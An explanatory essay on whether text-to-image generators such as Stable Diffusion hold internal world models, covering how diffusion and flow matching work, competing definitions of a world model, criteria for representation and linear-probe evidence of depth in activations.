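# Do Image Generators Have World Models? Criteria, Evidence and Tests

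## How text-to-image models make a picture and why scene structure is in question

A text-to-image model takes a written description, called a prompt, and produces a picture to match it. These models reached the general public in 2022, and people now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's systems alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Some of the models learned only from flat pictures and their captions. Their pictures still tend to look like views of a three-dimensional scene, in which distant things are small, light seems to come from a source, and a table hides the legs of whoever sits behind it.

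It is unclear what produces this. The network inside the generator may contain a world model, that is, an internal representation of the state of what the pictures depict (some definitions require much more), or it may have learned enough about patterns of pixels to make the same pictures without one. Much of the evidence comes from the steps between the prompt and the finished picture, so it helps to know those steps.

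### From noise to picture

Most image generators with a published design use diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to a photograph, and a neural network receives the noisy photograph and has to predict the noise. This is repeated across an enormous collection of photographs, with amounts of noise ranging from a light grain to static in which no trace of the photograph is visible. The training set in MOSI.AI's *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) holds about 3 billion images.

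Many current systems use flow matching, which a guide from the University of Virginia (2026) describes as a mathematically cleaner variant of diffusion that needs fewer steps. The arithmetic is short. In the version that *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba (the letters here are simpler), x is the clean image, n is an array of random numbers of the same size, and t is a number between 0 and 1. The program mixes the two:

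z = t·x + (1 − t)·n

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise and at t = 1 it is the clean image. The network receives z, t and an encoded form of the caption, and it has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the image:

v = x − n

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average squared difference between its prediction and the true v. If one number in the clean image is 2 and the noise at that spot is −1, the mixture at t = 0.25 is 0.25·2 + 0.75·(−1) = −0.25, and the true v is 3. Moving from −0.25 at speed 3 for the remaining 0.75 gives 2, the clean value. Older models such as Stable Diffusion predict the noise n instead of v. The choice matters little, because either quantity can be calculated from the other, given z and t.

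Distance, objects and light appear nowhere in this target. The network lowers its error by guessing numbers better, and in no other way.

To make a new picture, the program draws an array of pure noise, runs the network on it, moves the array a short way in the predicted direction, and repeats the process on the result. Each pass is a denoising step. The program takes many short steps because training with squared error rewards predicting averages. When the array is still nearly all noise and the prompt is "car in the street", a vast number of pictures remain possible, and the best single prediction is roughly their mean, which is a blur. A short move favours some of those pictures over others, so the next prediction is an average over a narrower set. After enough moves, the blur has become a picture of one particular street.

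The number of steps needed varies widely. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) gives timings for 50 steps with the company's base model and 16 with a faster version. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes cutting the number from 40 to 4 through distillation, in which developers train a second network to match the first one's results in fewer steps.

### The latent image, the prompt and the network

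Most of these systems apply noise to a compressed version of the picture rather than to its pixels. They compress it with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained together. An encoder turns the picture into a small grid of numbers, called the latent image, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from that grid. All the denoising happens on the latent image, and the decoder turns the result into pixels at the end. In these systems, the x in the formulas above is the latent image.

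The saving is considerable. The VAE of Qwen-Image-2.0 shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 16 and stores 64 numbers per grid cell. A colour picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels contains about 3.1 million values, and its latent image contains 262,144, a twelfth as many. (A "latent variable" is something else: a property of the scene, such as depth, that the data do not contain but that helps to explain them.)

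The prompt enters through a text encoder, a separate network that turns words into lists of numbers. Stable Diffusion uses the text half of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Cross-attention layers in the generator then let each cell of the grid use the words relevant to it, so the cells where the car is forming can use "car". Newer generators use much larger models as text encoders. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses Qwen3-VL, which can also interpret pictures and answer questions about them.

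Many systems also rewrite the prompt before denoising begins. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a language model to add lighting, materials and spatial arrangement that the user left out. In MOSS-Image, OpenAI's GPT-6 writes a full layout, including bounding boxes, which are the coordinates of a rectangle around each element. If the car in a finished picture stands in a sensible place on the road, a language model may have chosen that place, so the picture is weaker evidence of what the generator itself can do.

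The network that does the denoising, called the backbone, has two main designs. Stable Diffusion uses a U-Net, which shrinks the latent grid in stages, so that each cell represents a larger part of the picture, then enlarges it again while copying in fine detail from the shrinking stages. A diffusion transformer instead treats patches of the latent image as a sequence, much as a language model treats words, and at every layer each patch can use information from all the others. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers are increasingly used as backbones, including in Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. Both designs contain self-attention, which combines information from distant parts of the picture. Perspective seems to need something like it, since the two kerbs of a straight road have to converge on the same point.

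### Activations, depth maps and probes

Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. For example, at a given layer and denoising step, the grid cell where the car's bonnet will appear has its own list of several hundred numbers. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) examined the 16 self-attention layers of Stable Diffusion over 15 denoising steps, or 240 sets of activations per picture.

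A depth map records how far each point in a picture is from the camera. In a depth map of a street, the pixels of a car bumper 4 metres away might have the value 4, and those of a house 40 metres away the value 40. Some depth maps are relative, which means they give the order of points from near to far and the proportions between their distances, but not the distances in metres.

A depth estimator is a network that computes a depth map from an ordinary picture. MiDaS, a widely used one, produces a relative depth map from a single photograph, and Depth Anything 3 is a more recent example. Researchers need these tools because when a street is generated, there is no real street to measure. They have to treat the estimator's output as the correct depth, so its errors become errors in the reference data.

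A probe is a simple function that predicts a property of the scene from activations. Chen and colleagues' depth probe takes the activations a1, a2, … of one grid cell and computes a weighted sum:

predicted depth = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + wk·ak

If the 17th activation tends to be high and the 203rd low wherever MiDaS estimates that something is close, fitting the probe will give those two activations weights of opposite sign. The researchers fit the weights on some of the pictures and test them on others. They use a weighted sum because it can recover depth only if the activations already encode it almost directly. A more complex probe could compute depth itself, much as MiDaS does from pixels, so its success would reveal little about the generator.

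Even so, a probe that can draw on many activations may pick up a chance correlation. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights. The relevant result is how much better the probes do on the trained network. They also point out that a good score shows only a correlation. The generator might carry depth information without using it. To test whether it uses the information, researchers change the activations during generation and look at how the picture changes.

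### A car on a street

Chen and colleagues open their paper with the prompt "car in the street". A typical result shows a road that narrows and grows smoother toward the horizon. A car stands at the kerb, covering the lower half of a shop window and darkening the asphalt beneath it. The version of Stable Diffusion they studied was trained without explicit depth information, and they avoided the next version because its developers had built depth in. This raises the question of how a model trained without that information produces a road that recedes.

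One explanation is that the network learns surface statistics, which are regularities among pixels, patches and words that can be learned without representing the scene behind them. Pictures with "street" in the caption often contain a grey wedge that narrows from the bottom toward the middle. Dark patches tend to lie under car-shaped patches. On this account, the network needs no separate step to hide what is behind a car, because no photograph in the training set shows the part of a shop window that a car blocks. A network that reproduces such regularities closely enough will draw a convincing street without computing anything that corresponds to distance.

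The rival explanation is that the network has an internal model of the scene. Its activations first encode something like "this region is near, that one is far, and this region is a single object", and the network generates the pixels from that description. The car is then drawn large and covering part of the window because the model places it near the viewer and in front of the window.

A scene model in Stable Diffusion would itself be a product of statistics, since the network had nothing else to learn from, so the contrast between the two explanations is less sharp than it may sound. The dispute is over what the network computes while making the picture. A good picture of a car on a street cannot settle it, because both explanations predict one. Only a scene model, however, implies that some activations track distance and that altering them changes the picture in the right way. The two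 explanations may also predict different results for unusual requests. If the request is to remove the car, for example, the new picture has to show the part of the shop window that the car was hiding, without the car's shadow on the asphalt. Chen and colleagues found information about depth in Stable Diffusion's activations, but how much that establishes depends on the details of their tests.

The question of what a model can learn about space from still pictures alone is also easier to study in older models, because some newer ones were trained on more direct spatial information. The developers of Qwen-Image trained it in part with depth signals from DepthPro, another specialist estimator, so a sense of depth in that model is no surprise. Part of MOSS-Image's training data came with bounding boxes, which mark where things are. Black Forest Labs trained its FLUX 3 family on video and sound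 as well as still images, and its *FLUX 3* (2026) calls each medium "a projection of the same underlying reality". That phrase describes the company's aims and is not evidence about what the network contains. But video can show a street from a moving camera, which gives much more direct information about depth than any single photograph. Finding an excellent model of 3D space in FLUX 3 would therefore be weak evidence about what still pictures alone can teach.

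### Which generators researchers can look inside

Recording activations requires the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Some developers publish them, so anyone with suitable hardware can probe the activations and intervene on them. Others offer only a service that accepts prompts and returns pictures.

Much of the early work used Stable Diffusion, partly because its weights are open. Far better open models now exist. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026) reports that Alibaba released the model in September 2026, and Qwen offers the weights of a Turbo version for download under a research licence. FLUX 3 Image Klein followed in October. It has 5.6 billion parameters, and a compressed version runs on a home graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, so experiments on it need not be expensive. *i1* (2026) introduces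 a model with 3 billion parameters, released in June, that may be the most useful for the question about flat pictures. Its developers used only public datasets and published the training data and code along with the weights. Outsiders can therefore check what the network learned from, which they could not do with the weights alone.

OpenAI's systems are closed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reports that the company declined to say whether Images 2.0, released in the spring, is a diffusion model, an autoregressive model or a hybrid. (An autoregressive model builds a picture piece by piece and predicts each piece from those before it, as a language model does with words.) OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the training data in general terms as public internet data and material from partners, so nobody outside the company can tell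 whether it included depth labels. FLUX 3.1 Image, released on 3 December, falls between open and closed. According to *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), Black Forest Labs offers the model as a service and licenses FLUX weights to companies.

The closed systems also make the pictures that people like best. Arena (2026), which ranks models by users' votes, placed OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst first in its Art category on 29 November. The best open model, Qwen-Image-2.1, was outside the top fifteen. Votes on art measure taste more than geometry, so the gap in scene structure could be smaller or larger than the ranking suggests. Much of the detailed evidence about activations, however, comes from a 2022 U-Net, and applying it to the leading systems of 2026 means assuming that networks with different and sometimes undisclosed designs work in a similar way.

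Developers don't face this barrier. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) further trained Nano Banana Pro, a closed model from Google, to turn a photograph into a depth map drawn as a coloured picture. They mixed a small amount of such material into the model's original training data, which nobody outside Google could have done.

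## What definitions of a world model require

Whether an image generator has a world model depends on which of two main definitions is used. In robotics and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward), a world model predicts how the state of the world will change, usually in response to an action. In interpretability research, which studies what neural networks compute internally, a network can have a world model just by representing the state of the world at one moment. A still-image generator almost certainly doesn't meet the first definition, but experiments can test whether it meets the second.

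### Models that predict change

The idea of an internal model comes from psychology. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, defined a model as any physical or chemical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. One example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers. It looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of different frequencies to closely follow the height of the tide. Craik thought the brain might work in a similar way, translating outside events into neural patterns that interact to produce a prediction or an action. This lets an engineer try out several bridges in thought instead of building each one and sending a train over it.

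Craik required a model to work like its target only in the aspects under consideration, and expected every model to break down somewhere. A single wrong shadow therefore doesn't show that a generator has no model of light. His definition also seems to cover processes that take no noticeable time, such as a car's roof blocking sunlight from the asphalt beneath. A network whose internal steps paralleled that process would be a model in this sense, even if it only produced still pictures.

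Modern usage is mostly narrower. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent with three parts to play a car-racing video game. A variational autoencoder, the same kind of network that compresses pictures in many image generators, reduced each frame to 32 numbers. A second network predicted the next 32 numbers from the current ones, its memory and the agent's action. A tiny controller chose the actions. Ha and Schmidhuber used the term "world model" for the autoencoder and the predictor together.

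Ha and Schmidhuber also tested the agent without the predictor. With only the code for the current frame, it averaged 632 points over 100 trials, wobbled and missed the sharper corners. When it also had the predictor's memory, it averaged 906, above the 900 needed to solve the game. They concluded that the code for a single frame does not have much predictive power. On their terms, a still-image generator with an excellent autoencoder would still lack the predictor. However, a slightly larger controller raised the score without the predictor from 632 to 788, so a good description of a single frame is evidently enough for quite a lot of driving.

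Later definitions also emphasize change. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists in reinforcement learning often use the term narrowly, for a learned function that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and an action, plus a function that predicts the reward. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of research on robotic manipulation, describes disagreement over whether world models should generate video or predict a compressed version of what comes next. But it finds a consensus that they capture dynamics and the consequences of actions.

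The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines a world model as "a compression modeling of the state transition processes of the physical world", built with finite computing resources. It reserves the term for systems that hold an internal state, model how that state changes over time and make testable predictions. (Yann LeCun's objection that generating pixels wastes a network's capacity concerns how to train a world model, so it can wait.)

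The distinction that helps most with still pictures comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*. They divide the work of a world model into state estimation, which infers the current state S from observations, and state transition, which computes the next state from the current one and an action A:

next S = f(S, A)

A generator trained only on single photographs has had no examples of transitions. It could still estimate state, though incompletely, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, no single observation reveals velocity. A sharp photograph of a parked car can be identical to one of a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour.

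The denoising steps reduce the noise in one picture. The array changes from one step to the next, but no step corresponds to a later moment on the street, when the car would have moved. The steps are therefore not the missing transitions.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, rank visual generation on five levels. They put one-shot text-to-image generation on the lowest level and world modelling on the highest, which they label "future" and reserve for models that have internalised dynamics, physics and the effects of interventions. They don't require video for the highest level, which includes still images of scenes that respect gravity, fluid dynamics and the properties of materials. This is close to the reading of Craik in which a still picture can be the product of a modelled process.

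### Renderers, simulators and planners

Another approach sorts systems by what they deliver. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the team at Li's company, starts from a loop. An agent acts, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent receives observations, which give it only a partial view of that state. According to the essay, people apply the name "world model" to systems that output different parts of this loop:

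- A renderer outputs observations, in the form of pixels for human eyes.
- A simulator outputs state, such as geometry and physics that other programs can compute with.
- A planner outputs actions.

A system that makes still pictures is a renderer, and the essay credits Google's Nano Banana with "renderer-quality image generation". It says a renderer has "no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure". In its example, a generated drone shot of a city looks flawless from above, but the buildings fall apart when someone tries to drive between them.

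That may be true of many renderers, but it doesn't follow from the definition, which sorts systems by their outputs and not by what is inside them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* makes this objection, arguing that a single internal model could be decoded into pixels, states or actions, depending on the request. Gabeur and colleagues obtained depth maps, which describe state, from Nano Banana Pro after further training. Their results suggest that the line between a renderer and a system that outputs states can be thin. World Labs agrees that the same knowledge of geometry and physics underlies all three functions. Calling an image generator a "renderer" is therefore accurate but tells us very little about its activations.

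### A definition that needs only the current state

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define a world model so that experiments on activations can test for one. They require only a representation of the current state and leave the effects of actions to future work. They also do not infer a world model from good performance alone. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe position by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

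Their definition tracks how information gets from the world into a network and what becomes of it there. The table applies their symbols to an image generator during training, when there is a real photograph of a real street. (Capital Z has nothing to do with the noisy mixture z in the flow-matching formula.)

| Symbol | Meaning | In an image generator during training |
|---|---|---|
| W | The world | The street in front of the camera |
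| α | Observation function | Taking the photograph, writing the caption, compressing the picture, adding noise |
| X | Input | The noisy latent image, the noise level and the encoded caption |
| f1 | First part of the network | The layers up to the one under study |
| Z | Activations | The numbers at that layer |
| f2 | Rest of the network | The remaining layers |
| Y | Output | The predicted direction from noise to image |
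| M | Model space | For example, a depth map |
| φ | Modelling function | Measuring the depth of the real street |
| g | Map from activations to model | A probe |

The network as a whole computes f2(f1(x)). Its activations contain a world model M if, for every state w of the world,

φ(w) = g(f1(α(w)))

The left side goes directly from the street to its depth map, for instance with a laser scanner. The right side starts with a photograph of the street, adds noise, runs the first layers and applies the probe to the activations. If the scanner gives 4 metres for the car's bumper, the probe should too. Li and colleagues expect real networks to satisfy this only approximately. They add that an approximate fit allows a network to combine a world model with rough shortcuts, as a network that learned the board game Othello seems to do.

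Both φ and g have to come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance, because the definition would otherwise be empty. For g, "simple" usually means linear, as it did for Chen and colleagues' depth probe. For φ, it often has to mean understandable to people, because nobody can write down the physical world as a mathematical object.

Even with simple maps, there are trivial cases, and Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them.

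A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function gets the same M straight from the input X. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography, so a network that receives such counts may have learned no geography of its own. Photographs similarly contain simple cues to depth, since whatever appears near the bottom edge is usually close to the camera. An image generator can be tested by fitting the same kind of probe to its input, the noisy latent image. If X and Z differ greatly in size, this comparison may be unfair, and a random function from X to Z is a better control. Chen and colleagues used such a control when they probed a copy of Stable Diffusion with random weights.

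It is *emergent* if no equally simple function gets M from the output Y. A network trained to draw depth maps has to represent depth, so finding depth inside it isn't surprising. An ordinary generator outputs something close to pixels. MiDaS can calculate depth from pixels, but it is a large network, not a simple function, so its existence doesn't disqualify the generator. Li and colleagues also use "emergent" more loosely for a world model that doesn't follow trivially from either the input or the output.

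These two conditions still allow a world model that does nothing. Li and colleagues imagine activations in two parts, Z1 and Z2, where Z1 contains a perfect world model and the later layers look only at Z2. To exclude this, they call a world model *causal* if it determines some varying aspect A of the output. If h is a function that reads this aspect from the output, there has to be a function φ2 such that

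h(f2(z)) = φ2(g(z))

Their example is a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Its developers found one neuron that tracked whether the writer was pleased. The network wrote positive reviews when they fixed that neuron at one and negative reviews when they fixed it at zero. In an image generator, A could be how far away the car appears. Raising the depth values in the activations should produce a car that looks more distant. One pass moves the array only a short way toward a picture, so a useful test has to follow the change through to the finished picture.

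A world model is *causally complete* if M determines the whole output. No depth map could be causally complete, because a red car and a blue car of the same shape have the same depth map. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete world model inside ChatGPT, and the weaker condition is also the realistic one for image generators.

Finally, a world model is *local* if the equations hold only for a subset of world states. A generator might represent depth well for streets and rooms but badly for X-rays or underwater scenes. Li and colleagues speculate that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. If they are right, we should ask which kinds of scenes a generator models.

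The framework fits older generators less well than the table suggests, because it assumes that everything the later layers receive passes through Z. In a U-Net, the fine detail copied from the shrinking stages bypasses the middle layers. A probe can still read one layer, but if researchers edit the depth only at that layer, the original depth may reach the picture by another route. The edit may then fail even though the network uses depth. Researchers met a similar problem in the Othello network, where editing several layers worked better than editing one. A failed edit to a single layer is therefore weak evidence that a generator does not use its scene information.

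### When there is no scene to observe

A larger difficulty arises when the generator makes a new picture from noise and a prompt. There is no street, so there is no w for the camera to record and nothing for φ to measure. The left side of Li and colleagues' equation is therefore undefined. None of their examples is an image generator.

One solution is to test the network under its training conditions. Researchers could scan real streets with a laser, photograph them, add noise to the photographs, run a single pass and compare the probe's depth with the scan. Every term in the definition then has a meaning, and the activations can represent an actual place correctly or incorrectly. They can't be correct at every noise level, though. Suppose the noise hides whether a spot shows a car at 4 metres or a wall at 12, and both are equally likely. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error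 is 8 metres, which is wrong in either case.

Findings from noisy photographs should apply at least roughly to generation, because the weights are the same and the inputs are similar. With a perfectly trained network and very small steps, the half-finished arrays at each noise level would have the same statistical distribution as photographs with that much noise. Real generators only approximate this, and a prompt for something nobody has photographed may produce inputs very different from those in the test.

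The alternative is to treat the scene in the finished picture as the world. Chen and colleagues did this when they used MiDaS's depth estimates for the generated image as the correct depth. This is practical, but it changes what a match means. During generation, activations are more like an architect's plan than a surveyor's map. They come before the picture, so if the two differ, the fault may lie in the later steps of generation rather than in the activations. A match between early activations and the finished picture shows that the network settled the layout before it drew the details, but not that it has correct information about any real place.

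Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) discuss the same problem for minds in *Use and usability*. If a state represents something only by depending on it, it is unclear what imagination and hallucination represent, because the imagined thing isn't there to depend on. They suggest that definitions based on how a state is used may handle such cases better. This seems right for a generator. The best reason to say that certain activations represent the distance of a car that doesn't exist is that the rest of the network uses them to draw the car at that distance.

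### What philosophers ask of a representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have worked on this question for much longer, and they rarely accept that carrying information about something is enough to represent it. On the loosest view that Baker and colleagues describe, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement and green leaves represent past sunlight. By this standard, every image generator represents depth, because the input already carries information about depth.

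On stricter views, the format of the information also matters. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain enough information to identify an object, but in a form the brain has to process heavily before it can use it. Much the same is true of depth information in a noisy latent image. This is a good reason to insist on simple probes, which test whether the network has put the information into a form that its next layers could easily use. But linear probes rest on an assumption about what later layers can read, so a failed probe may only mean that the information is in another format.

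Many philosophers also look for structural similarity. The philosopher Marco Facchin describes structural representations as representing their targets because they have a similar structure to them. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine* finds this idea in Craik's work and combines it with his emphasis on prediction. Suppose a bumper is 4 metres away, a lamp post 8 and a house 40. If the matching activations lie along a line in the same order and with the same proportions, they preserve the relations between the three distances. A photograph's file number can identify the same scene exactly without preserving any of these relations. A linear probe that works on new pictures is evidence of a modest structural similarity, at least for the one property it predicts.

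Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned such ideas into three criteria for neural networks. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding wrote about language models and illustrated the third criterion with a network that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A natural explanation is that the network mistook "waltzes" for a verb, which makes sense only if it can misrepresent parts of speech. Harding proposed testing use by removing the information from the activations and testing misrepresentation by correcting it.

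The second test would work on pictures too. Suppose a generator draws a lamp post in front of a car's bonnet when the rest of the picture requires the post to be behind it. If the activations represent the post as nearer than the car, and changing that value moves the post behind the bonnet, then a misrepresentation explains the mistake. If the activations represent the order correctly, the fault lies in how later layers used it, which Baker and colleagues call misuse.

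It is less clear that the possibility of error should be a separate criterion. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts all three of Harding's criteria and holds that a state can represent only if it can also misrepresent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that misrepresentation alone explains nothing and has no place in a list for diagnosing representations. It also objects to tying representation to a single task, because that makes the resulting claims less general. The first objection is convincing for image generators. Once researchers know that a network uses its depth values to place objects, and have an independent measure of where the objects belong, they can already identify errors, so a separate criterion adds little.

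### Five criteria and four imagined systems

Most of what these definitions require comes down to five criteria:

- *Decodable latent variables.* A simple probe predicts a property of the scene, such as depth, from the activations for new pictures. It does so better than the same kind of probe on the network's input, on its output or on the activations of an untrained copy.
- *Causally used state.* Changing that property in the activations changes the picture as the same change in the scene would.
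- *Compression into generative factors.* The network describes scenes with far fewer numbers than the pictures contain, and these numbers separate into causes such as pose, shape and light direction, each of which can change without the others.
- *Counterfactual consistency.* When one thing in a scene changes, everything that depends on it changes accordingly and the rest stays the same, a requirement that the theory of causal models makes exact.
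- *Support for novel inferences.* The system reaches correct conclusions about a scene in tasks for which nobody trained or programmed it.

The first two criteria come from interpretability research, and the philosophers support them. Compression is central to the Shanghai definition, and Baker and colleagues list disentanglement among the properties that make information usable. The last two criteria are the part of Craik's trial of alternatives that still applies when nothing moves. A still-image generator can't predict where the car will be in a second, but it can show what the street would look like if the car were somewhere else. Someone who thinks a world model has to predict change over time could accept that a generator meets all five criteria and still not call it a world model.

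Four imagined systems help show that the criteria differ. Each receives the prompt "car in the street" and produces a convincing picture.

The first is an archive that holds millions of photographs and returns the one whose caption best fits the request. The perspective is always correct because a camera took the picture. The archive only selects a file number, and no simple function turns file numbers into depth maps for new photographs. The stored pixels do contain information about depth, but the archive does nothing to make it easier to extract. If the user asks for the same car two metres further back, the archive returns another photograph, taken on a different street.

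The second is a graphics engine like those in video games. It calculates pixels from a file that lists the shape, position and material of every object and the direction of the sun. Anyone can read the depth from the file, and editing it changes the picture correctly. The file is small compared with the pictures it can produce, and it has separate entries for separate causes. When the car moves, the engine recalculates its shadow and the part of the shop window that it hides. However, the engine is given the file as input, so its model of the scene isn't learned in Li and colleagues' sense. The engine also computes only pixels. The file contains enough information to work out whether the driver has room to open the door, but somebody would have to write extra code to do it.

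The third is a network with an idle depth channel, a version of the Z1 and Z2 example. One group of activations accurately encodes the depth of every point, but no later layer uses them. The rest of the network produces the picture from surface statistics. A probe on those activations would get a perfect score, yet doubling every depth value would not change the picture.

The fourth is a program that stitches together small squares copied from photographs, choosing each one to match the edges of its neighbours. It can produce streets that nobody has photographed, so novelty alone isn't evidence of a world model. It also compresses, in a sense, because a few thousand squares can make an enormous number of pictures. But no square represents the direction of the sun, and an evening version of the same street would need new squares almost everywhere. A probe on the list of squares might predict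 depth better than chance, since asphalt squares at the bottom of a picture tend to show nearby road. The same probe would do about as well on the finished picture, so the information isn't emergent. If the user deletes the car, the program fills the hole with matching wall and leaves the shadow on the road.

| Criterion | Archive | Graphics engine | Idle depth channel | Patch stitcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
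| Decodable latent variables | No | Yes, but not learned | Yes | No |
| Causally used state | No | Yes | No | No |
| Compression into generative factors | No | Yes | No | No, only into patches |
| Counterfactual consistency | No | Yes | No | No, only matching edges |
| Support for novel inferences | No | Only with added code | Only with an added reader | No |

The added reader in the last row matters for interpreting real experiments. A developer could train a small network on the idle channel and get a system that estimates distances very well, even though the depth information still had no effect on its pictures. If a generator learns to estimate depth after a little extra training, this shows that useful information was available, but not that the generator uses it when making images.

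Small changes to the imagined systems show how the remaining criteria differ. An archive large enough to hold every street with every possible edit would pass any test of counterfactual consistency but still have no internal depth, much like the tic-tac-toe table. Some games save computing time by painting shadows permanently onto the ground. Such an engine can have separate entries for the car and the sun, both of which affect the picture, but when the car drives off, its shadow stays behind. Another engine might store only a full depth map and colour it in. Its depth would be readable and used, but the car's shape, its position and the camera's viewpoint would be mixed together in the same values.

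In practice, tests of causal use depend on decoding. Researchers can't deliberately change a car's depth in the activations until they have found where and how the network encodes that depth, so most experiments on image generators begin with a probe.

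## Can the scene be read from the model's activations?

At least some of the scene can be read from Stable Diffusion's activations. A weighted sum of them predicts rough distances and the outline of the main object in new pictures, even a third of the way through denoising, when the picture still looks like noise to a person. How strong this evidence is depends on what else could explain the accuracy of these predictions.

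### What a probe has to beat

Under the decodability criterion, a probe's high score counts only if it beats the score of the same kind of probe on the network's input, its output or the activations of an untrained copy. Without this comparison, almost any network would pass. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether language models saw test questions during training, explains that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input.

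The usual remedy is to restrict the probe and run controls. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes for language models a second task with randomised labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the resulting measure:

selectivity = performance on the real task − performance on the control task

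If a probe gets 90% of the real labels right and 85% of the random ones, its selectivity is 5 points, and memorization may explain most of its success. According to Belinkov's review, linear probes tend to have high selectivity and non-linear ones low selectivity. For pictures, a similar control would pair each picture's activations with the depth map of a different picture.

Another control keeps the correct labels but trains the probe on activations from an untrained copy of the network. This copy still passes on much of its input in scrambled form, so the probe's score shows how much it can extract when the network has learned nothing.

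### Depth in Stable Diffusion

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion v1.4, each from a different prompt and different noise, in 15 denoising steps. They discarded pictures with explicit content, visibly corrupted ones (about 10%) and ones without depth, such as black-and-white comic art. They also removed pictures in which TRACER, a network that outlines the most eye-catching object, found nothing. They fitted the probes on 246 of the remaining 617 pictures and tested them on the other 371.

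MiDaS supplied the depth labels. The researchers fitted a separate probe for each self-attention layer at each step. One of the best layers has a 16 by 16 grid of cells with 1,280 activations each. The probe applies the same 1,280 weights to every cell, which gives 256 numbers, then interpolates them to the picture's 512 by 512 pixels. Each number therefore stands for a square 32 pixels wide.

The probe takes a weighted sum of the activations within one cell, so it cannot compare one part of the picture with another. Estimating depth normally requires such comparisons, since a patch of asphalt can look much the same at 5 metres and at 15. If the probe still gives the right distance, the generator has probably already combined information from the rest of the picture into that cell. The results for convolutional layers, which combine only neighbouring cells, fit this explanation. They were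 weaker, and improved only where the grid had shrunk to 8 by 8, so that a small neighbourhood covered much of the picture.

Chen and colleagues scored depth predictions by root mean squared error, where lower is better. They scored predictions of the main object's area by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of pixels that two areas share, divided by the sum of their sizes, so a perfect match scores 1.

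| Activations probed | Step | Depth error | Object overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained generator | 5 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Trained generator | 15 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| VAE | 5 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| VAE | 15 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Generator with random weights | 15 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

MiDaS's scale has no unit, so the depth errors are hard to interpret without a comparison. Shifting a correct depth map by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically produces a median error of 1.02. The probe on the random network was about as wrong as this badly misplaced map, and the probe on the trained network was about half as wrong.

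The VAE rows show how much can be read from the latent image alone, because the VAE's decoder starts from the same latent image that the generator has been denoising. Depth is hard to read from the VAE even when the latent image is finished. The outline of the main object is fairly easy to read from the VAE by step 15 (0.71), so the generator scores only modestly higher at that point. At step 5, however, the VAE scores only 0.15 and the generator scores 0.84. The evidence that the network produces readable information beyond what its input and output already show is therefore strongest for depth, and for objects it is strong only in the early steps.

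The most surprising part of the result is how early this information appears. In one example, the probe recovered the layout of a hotel room at step 5, while MiDaS failed on the half-finished picture until step 11. MiDaS was trained on natural images without this kind of noise, so its failure alone doesn't prove much. The VAE's depth error of 0.96 at step 5 is the better comparison.

### Labels from the finished picture

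Every label in this experiment is another network's estimate from the finished picture, which limits the conclusion in several ways.

MiDaS's scale is uneven because its output is proportional to the inverse of distance. Objects at 4 and 8 metres have values of 0.25 and 0.125, while houses at 40 and 80 metres have values of 0.025 and 0.0125. Confusing the two houses therefore produces an error a tenth as large as confusing the two nearby objects, so a good score is mostly evidence about whatever is close to the camera.

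The labels also hide any mismatch between the generator's internal scene and its finished picture. If the internal scene first has a car at 4 metres but the finished picture shows it at 6, the experiment counts the internal scene as wrong. Removing corrupted pictures makes this worse, because the two seem most likely to differ in those cases.

A more serious worry is that the probe may be using object categories rather than geometry. Sky is far away, the floor at the bottom of a picture is near, and people usually stand in the foreground. If the activations encoded only which regions were sky, floor and person, a weighted sum of them would still give a fairly accurate depth map. Comparison with the random network can't rule this out, because its activations don't encode such categories clearly either.

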